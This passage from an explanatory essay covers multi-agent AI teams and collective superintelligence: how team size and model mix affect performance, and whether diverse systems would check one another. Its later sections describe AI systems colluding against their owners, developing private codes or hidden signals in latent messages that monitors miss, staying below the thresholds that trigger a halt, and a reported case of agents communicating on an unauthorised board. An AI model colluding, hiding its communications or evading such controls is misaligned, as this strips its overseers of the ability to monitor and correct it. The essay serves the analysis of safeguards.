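which gives 157 turns for ten agents, about 22 times as many as for one. With a fixed budget, each agent then has little left for thinking about the task. The formula extrapolates from small teams of three or four agents, so the figure for ten is only a rough guide.

The best team size also depends on the model. On one set of tasks, teams of the older Gemini 2.0 Flash kept improving up to seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. Total token use kept rising as teams grew, and lower use per agent doesn't show that the applications were better.

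More messages stop helping after a point, too. Hybrid teams took 60% more turns than centralised ones but had a slightly lower success rate. They also had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and two agents claiming the same job. Kim, Gu and colleagues found these failures in 12.4% of cases for hybrid teams and 1.8% for centralised ones.

### Mixed teams against teams of copies

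Copies of one model can divide work, but they all have the same skills. To test whether mixing models helps, Jiang and colleagues studied pairs in which one model writes a plan and the other carries it out. They tried all 16 ways of filling the two roles with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1, and compared teams at equal dollar cost.

Jiang and colleagues report their largest gain, 44 points, in software repair, where GPT-5.4 as planner and MiniMax as executor solved 76.2% of tasks. They measured this gain against a blend of the two models' single-model teams at the same cost. That comparison favors the mixed pair because MiniMax, which solved only 20.2% of tasks when it filled both roles, lowers the blend's score. The pair's gain was 8 points over the best team of copies of any one of the four models at the same cost. By this stricter standard, the best mixed pairs for tool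 use, mathematics and medical records gained 7, 9 and 2 points.

Even these gains are for pairs chosen after the results were known. The averages in the table cover all the results, so they show what to expect from an untested mixed pair.

| Task | Average of 4 single-model pairs | Average of 12 mixed pairs | Best single-model pair | Best mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | 65.7% | 67.4% | 72.4% | 80.4% |
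| Repairing software (SWE-bench Lite) | 55.7% | 53.8% | 68.2% | 76.2% |
| Medical records (MedAgentBench) | 82.1% | 82.6% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Financial documents (FinanceBench) | 48.4% | 42.8% | 54.7% | 53.3% |
| Mathematics (IMO-AnswerBench) | 64.0% | 69.1% | 80.2% | 76.0% |

Across the five sets of tasks, mixed pairs and single-model pairs both averaged 63%. Only 12 of the 60 mixed results beat what either model achieved when it filled both roles. Mixing models therefore brought no general advantage, and results depended mainly on which model filled which role. When GPT-5.4 and MiniMax swapped roles, their software repair score fell from 76.2% to 48.1%. Claude and GLM could each solve about two-thirds of these repair tasks alone, but they solved only 32% with Claude planning and GLM executing.

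Mixed pairs had a clearer advantage in cost. The executor usually costs far more to run than the planner because it keeps rereading the results of its own actions. In mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.2% at $1.28 per task as both planner and executor. When Opus planned and the much cheaper Qwen3.5-27B executed, the pair scored 80.6% at $0.11. If the warehouse has a strong model and the haulage firm has a cheap one, the strong model may only need to write the plan.

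Jiang and colleagues also added a third model to check the plan before it was carried out. For tool use, when GLM planned and MiniMax executed, the success rate rose from 69.9% to 83.8% with GPT-5.4 as checker. When GPT-5.4 planned and GLM checked, the rate fell from 80.4% to 75.3%. Checking seems to help only if the checker is at least as good at planning as the planner. Teams that used one model in all three roles scored between 68.7% and 72.4%, so the extra step alone can't account for the 83.8%.

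Kim, Gu and colleagues had less success with mixed teams. They tried 13 on web research, nearly all of which combined a strong and a weak model from the same developer. All seven centralised teams did worse than a team made up only of the stronger model, by 12.6 points on average, while the six decentralised teams did 2 points better on average. One of the centralised results is doubtful because the paper gives two scores, 32% and 43%, for the Claude team used as the baseline. The only team with models from two developers put Gemini 2.5 Pro in charge of GPT-5 and scored 17%, 20 points below its baseline. One pair is weak evidence, but the result fits the survival game in which every mixed team coordinated less well than the average of its members' own teams.

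### How teams fail

In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a taxonomy of failures in teams of language models. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 records of teams at work, from seven software frameworks, into 14 kinds of failure in three categories. The examples in the table use failure names that *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists from the taxonomy.

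| Category | Examples | In the delivery case |
|---|---|---|
| System design | an agent disobeys the task specification | the order asks for a van with a lift, and B books one without |
| Misalignment between agents | an agent fails to ask for clarification, withholds information or ignores another's input | B doesn't ask which time zone the date refers to |
| Task verification | an agent stops too early or approves a wrong result | B reports "completed" while the chairs are outside a locked school |

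Failures in the last two categories can build on each other. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two such cases, both in teams that had to estimate probabilities. In one, the agents criticised each other's answers until a correct minority view disappeared. Debate can therefore make members' errors more correlated, which removes the main benefit of asking several models. In the other, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

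Some failures should become rarer as models improve. For example, *MASLab* (2025) analysed a team framework running on the small model Qwen-2.5-14B and found that 57% of its failures on a set of mathematics problems came from output in the wrong format rather than from wrong answers. However, Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), argue that better models won't be enough, because a badly organised group can fail even if every member is capable.

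## What this means for a collective superintelligence

Capable models can still make a poor team if nobody organises them well. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the usual definition of collective superintelligence, named two ways to improve a collective: adding members and organising them better. Adding members is easy because models can be copied, but organising them is much harder, especially when they come from different developers.

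### Bostrom's three forms

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on forms of superintelligence, summarises the three he distinguished. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that interact. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, just as humans can do intellectual work that other animals couldn't do no matter how much time they had.

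According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, a collective superintelligence must vastly outperform every current cognitive system across many very general domains. Large companies don't qualify, although AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* calls them strong examples of collective intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more concrete threshold for artificial superintelligence of any form. It should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time.

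A faster mind is sometimes more useful than more minds. In an example from the reading guide, a person who works ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. A collective needs tasks that divide into parts, and its members have to spend time communicating. The guide suggests that a fast mind could therefore do anything a comparable collective could, at least as well. One counterexample it considers is that members of a group often have different knowledge and approaches, but it largely sets this aside because a single fast mind could also vary its approach over time.

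Bostrom thought that each form could eventually lead to the others, for instance if a collective designed a better mind. organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's* also quotes him asking whether the internet might become more than "the backbone of a loosely integrated collective superintelligence" and house a unified intellect instead. He found this at least conceivable. If he was right, the second and third forms differ partly in how tightly their members are integrated, and a network of ordinary systems might become much more capable without any of its members improving.

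### What integration requires

It isn't obvious when many systems have become one. A reader's comment on the essay *AGIs as collectives* suggests that two groups of computers are separate AIs if both would still pursue goals competently after every cable between them was cut. A and B would clearly pass this test, since the warehouse would go on managing its stock without the haulage firm. Hu, Jia and colleagues spread the layers of one model over an NVIDIA machine and an AMD machine. Neither machine held a complete model, so cutting the cable would have left no working AI on either side.

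By this test, a fast connection is not enough to make two systems one. Two copies of a model could exchange their entire KV caches a thousand times a second, and each would still work well if they were disconnected. The layers of a single model depend on each other because they were trained together for the same objective. *AGIs as collectives* argues that this makes the layers work together very efficiently, and that for the same reason a human with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans collaborating.

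Nobody has trained A and B in this way, and even the experiments on latent communication trained only a translator between the models. Training the models jointly would require tracing each error back through both of them, and the owners would have to give each other full access. After that, neither owner could update its model without the risk of breaking the connection. These constraints would matter much more than the speed of the network linking the models.

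Training separate agents on their joint results is a looser alternative, but it is hard to tell which agent deserves credit for a result. Suppose agent B tries a new way of planning routes that would save fuel if agent A changed its loading times to match. Until A does, the vans arrive at the wrong time and the joint result gets worse, so training teaches B to abandon the new method. *AGIs as collectives* describes this problem and concludes that a collective may be harder to retrain than a single system.

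The one advantage of the looser arrangement is that a collective can change its rules for dividing work, settling disputes or passing on information, whereas the parts of a trained network fit together rigidly. Humans have improved their institutions far more easily than their brains. The reader who proposed the cable test doubted that this carries over to AI, because software is much easier to modify than a brain.

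### The patchwork hypothesis

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do, may first appear in a network of individually less capable systems. They call this *patchwork AGI*. In their example, a company wants a report on another firm's finances. One agent plans the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The first agent then writes the report, which none of the four could have produced alone.

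Tomašev and colleagues' main argument is economic. The most capable model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough, which creates a market for specialized models. Other developers then profit from software that sends each task to the right one. Standards such as A2A and MCP reduce the cost of adding another agent, and the researchers think these standards may do as much to produce general intelligence as improvements in the agents themselves.

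The change could be sudden, for instance if a network that already had all the necessary skills gained better software for distributing tasks. It could also go unnoticed, because developers test their own models and nobody is responsible for testing the network. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of information. Such a network might hire people for narrow jobs, such as carrying chairs into a school, while the agents set the objectives.

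The engineer Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed a similar picture, in which advanced AI consists of many services rather than one agent with its own goals. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that systems with many components have since become dominant. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) credits him with foreseeing this before ChatGPT.

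The patchwork hypothesis depends on single models continuing to have large gaps in their abilities, and some of those gaps are closing quickly. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. By May 2026 METR, which tests AI systems, put the figure for one model at 16 hours or more. The argument from cost is stronger, because specialists can remain cheaper even when one model can do everything. Jiang and colleagues supported this argument by pairing a strong planner with a cheap executor, but the pair was only cheaper than the strong model, not more capable. Low prices could produce a very large network of agents that is no more intelligent than its best member.

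### Societies of minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also expect networks to win, because they argue that intelligence has always grown through social organisation. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language allowed each generation to build on what the last had learned, and writing and bureaucracy allowed institutions to coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their effect on the economy, so in this sense the accounting system was more intelligent than he was.

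Evans and colleagues see the same pattern inside language models. In earlier work, they found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B carry on something like a debate as they work, using different points of view to question and correct their reasoning. The models came to do this even though their developers had rewarded only correct answers. When the researchers strengthened this conversational style, the results indicated that it was a cause of the models' better reasoning. Evans and colleagues therefore recommend building institutions for AI agents with roles that, like judge and attorney, work in much the same way whoever fills them.

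In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) make a related argument about science. They expect deep breakthroughs to come from groups of AI agents that think differently rather than from a single superintelligent agent. They draw on formal results about complex systems and research into organisations.

The debates inside reasoning models are limited support for mixed groups. Both sides of such a debate come from the same weights, which suggests that a single model can supply much of the disagreement that makes a group useful, so the finding fits a collective of copies just as well. The history of human societies is also an uncertain guide, because humans had no other way to combine their minds. People could not copy themselves or average their knowledge with a colleague's, as two copies of a model can.

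Evans and colleagues also mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of a society of agents. *Autoreflection* (2026) cites an analysis by Ning Li that found both human influence and real autonomous activity on the site, where tens of thousands of agents were interacting. Moltbook is poor evidence of what agents do on their own, because readers often can't tell whether an agent wrote a post unprompted or a person was pretending to be an agent.

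### Copies against mixed groups

A developer that has paid to train one very capable model can run more copies for the price of the hardware. It has good reason to do so and to let the copies share what they learn, which they can do by using each other's internal states and averaging the changes to their weights. Bostrom listed well-aligned goals as another benefit of duplication, and Tomašev and colleagues agree that using copies reduces conflicting goals within a collective. Genewein and colleagues add that a single coordinating agent could communicate directly with every member, so the collective would need fewer layers of management than a human organisation.

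Copies could also multiply much faster than people can train successors. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Universities would need years to train that many people. A company could start 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours by postponing other work, or within weeks if it had to install more chips. The artificial researchers would still have to wait for physical experiments, which copying doesn't speed up.

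A mixed group lacks most of these advantages. Its members have to learn from each other's outputs, like Hinton's mortal computers. They also need some other basis for trusting each other. But they may have skills and knowledge that a group of copies would lack, however large it was.

| | Copies of one model | Models from different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | text, internal states without translation, and changes to the weights | text, and translated internal states if the owners allow it |
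| Trust | the weights match, but the instructions may differ | depends on tests, proof of what each is running, or contracts |
| Diversity | comes from different instructions, data and later training | also comes from the original training, although much of the data overlaps |
| Shared faults | a fault in the weights affects every copy | some faults affect only some of the members |

The last row could matter most when the members check each other's work. Suppose three models inspect a plan, and each misses a dangerous fault 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it once in a thousand plans. If they always make the same mistakes, all three miss it once in ten, and the second and third inspections add nothing. Suppose instead that the models respond identically on 40% of plans and independently on the rest. The chance that all of them miss the fault is then 0.4 ×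 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.001, or about 4%. Using different models would still be better than using copies, but they would all miss the fault about 40 times as often as three unrelated inspectors would.

Genewein and colleagues consider it an open research question whether a group of near-identical models can gain as much from working together as a varied group. In human organisations, they write, collective intelligence seems to depend on working in parallel and on specialisation. Present teams of AI agents benefit mostly from parallel work, because their specialisation often consists of little more than a different prompt. They say the outcome could be a huge collective of similar members that constantly share what they know, or a market of very different specialists.

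Models can be related to different degrees, so the choice is not only between exact copies and unrelated systems. Two systems may be exact duplicates, including their memories, or have the same weights but different experiences. They may also start from the same model and receive different further training, or differ in everything from their design to their data. A developer could take a general model, train one copy to plan and another to negotiate, and then duplicate each as needed. The specialists would probably keep partly compatible internal representations, as the three embedding models built on BERT did after separate further training. They would probably also share some of the original model's faults.

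Ownership may determine whether a collective consists of copies or different models before performance does. A and B are different models because two firms chose their suppliers separately, and nobody selected the pair for complementary skills. Within one company, copies and their specialised descendants have clear advantages, and the company can give them all the same aim. Between companies, a mixed group is likely as long as several developers sell good models. If one developer's model became so much better that every firm rented it, A and B would be copies with opposing instructions. They could understand each other's internal states, but each would still have its owner's reasons to mislead the other. The economy would also depend on a single set of weights, so one fault could affect the warehouse, the haulage firm and any AI auditor they hired to settle a dispute.

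### Whether different systems would check one another

Bostrom pointed out that a society with more collective superintelligence, as he defines it, is not necessarily better off, or even wiser. One hope is that the members will keep each other honest. Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion becomes harder as systems differ more in their abilities, knowledge, situations and roles, especially if some roles are adversarial, such as auditor or competitor. People could then use very capable systems to answer important questions without trusting any one of them.

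Suppose 20 systems could all gain by hiding something from their owners, and each has a 10% chance of reporting the plan. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they are copies that all respond to the situation in the same way, the chance is 90%, the same as for a single system. Drexler's argument therefore applies mainly to systems that differ. Operators can make collusion harder still by giving the systems no shared clock, so they can't time their actions together. They can also rerun a system from a saved state to see whether it behaves the same way when circumstances change.

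Evans and colleagues want governments to use the same principle. A labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, for example, and a court's AI could check another branch of government's risk assessments. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* reports a more radical version of the idea. The researchers claim to have shown that perfect alignment of AI with human wishes is mathematically impossible, and suggest aiming instead for a varied population of systems that correct each other.

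The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects this hope. According to *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), one of his concerns is that several equally powerful AGIs with different goals would cooperate well enough to act as one. The systems might respect each other's interests and keep a balance of power among themselves, but people would face what amounted to an unchecked government. The systems wouldn't need to like each other to cooperate this way. A warehouse system and a haulage system could want different things and still both benefit from agreeing to overcharge the school.

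Research on cooperation between programs offers several ways to enforce an agreement between AI systems. The systems could make binding promises if they could read each other's code, prove what code they are running, or merge into a joint successor. People couldn't take part on equal terms, because nobody can inspect a human mind as one might inspect a program. The tools that would let two systems trust each other could also weaken them as checks on each other. Neural networks are currently too opaque for most of these tools to work, which hinders both honest cooperation and collusion.

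Systems can also collude without any agreement. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by reacting to the market. Drexler's argument covers systems that might conspire, but an audit can also fail when every system is honest. An auditor that tends to make the same mistakes as the planner could overlook a problem and approve a harmful plan.

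Making each system safe on its own also isn't enough. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) notes that agents can each obey their rules and still produce a harmful result when they delegate work and combine their abilities. For example, agent A might give agent B only the customer details needed for a delivery, and B might give a third agent only what is needed for billing, until an agent further along has enough information to work out when a building is empty. The paper acknowledges that its proposed system would monitor single agents and pairs of agents but would not analyse the network as a whole.

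Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless think that a network may be easier to govern than one powerful mind, because its members deal with each other in the open, where people can regulate them. They propose giving every agent an identity tied to a legal owner. Before accepting a risky job, an agent would deposit money that it would lose if it behaved badly, and trading would halt automatically if activity rose suspiciously fast. They also name some weaknesses of these measures. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless competitors may take its business. Agents may learn to keep their activity just below the level that triggers a halt. A person or group of agents that captured the central registry could turn the controls off.

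### Messages that people cannot read

These safeguards work much better if supervisors can read what the agents send each other. *AGIs as collectives* suggests that a collective may be easier to understand than a single system, because separate systems need a standardised language, while the parts of one network can communicate in any form that training produces. Human language carries far less information than human thought, and limited bandwidth between AI systems might similarly force them to state the important points in a form that people could follow.

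A reader of the essay replied that such a limit could have the opposite effect. Systems that may send only a few bits have a reason to compress their messages, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decompress it. Limiting bandwidth therefore doesn't guarantee readable messages. Supervisors would have to require ordinary language and also check that words had kept their ordinary meaning, because agents can develop private codes, as the networks in Bouchacourt and Baroni's game did.

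Latent communication is appealing because it can save computation, but people can't read the messages. Draft-KV, the method that passed the mismatched-message test most convincingly, still had the sender write a draft. If later methods also work best when the sender writes something down, developers could, with very little extra work, keep the draft for supervisors to read.

Caches would be harder to store for later inspection than text. A network that sent a million messages a day would have to store 27 terabytes of caches, at 27 megabytes each, compared with at most 4 gigabytes of text. That is still too much text for people to read, but a monitoring program could search it for names, prices or signs of a secret agreement, which it could not do in the same way with caches.

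Supervisors might instead pass each cache to their own model and have it write out the contents. This would recover at least part of the message, since Chen and colleagues' receiver could answer most of the arithmetic questions it received only through a related model's cache. But a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the cache held nothing else. A translator is trained to preserve what helps with its training tasks, so it could easily lose a hidden signal that the intended receiver could pick up. If the receiver's developer updated it, the supervisors' text might also stop matching what the receiver got from the cache.

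A required channel helps only if the agents use no other. In August 2026 METR reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. This is strong evidence that agents can communicate on a large scale outside the channels their developer intended. But all of these agents came from one developer, so the report doesn't show whether separately built systems could do this as easily.
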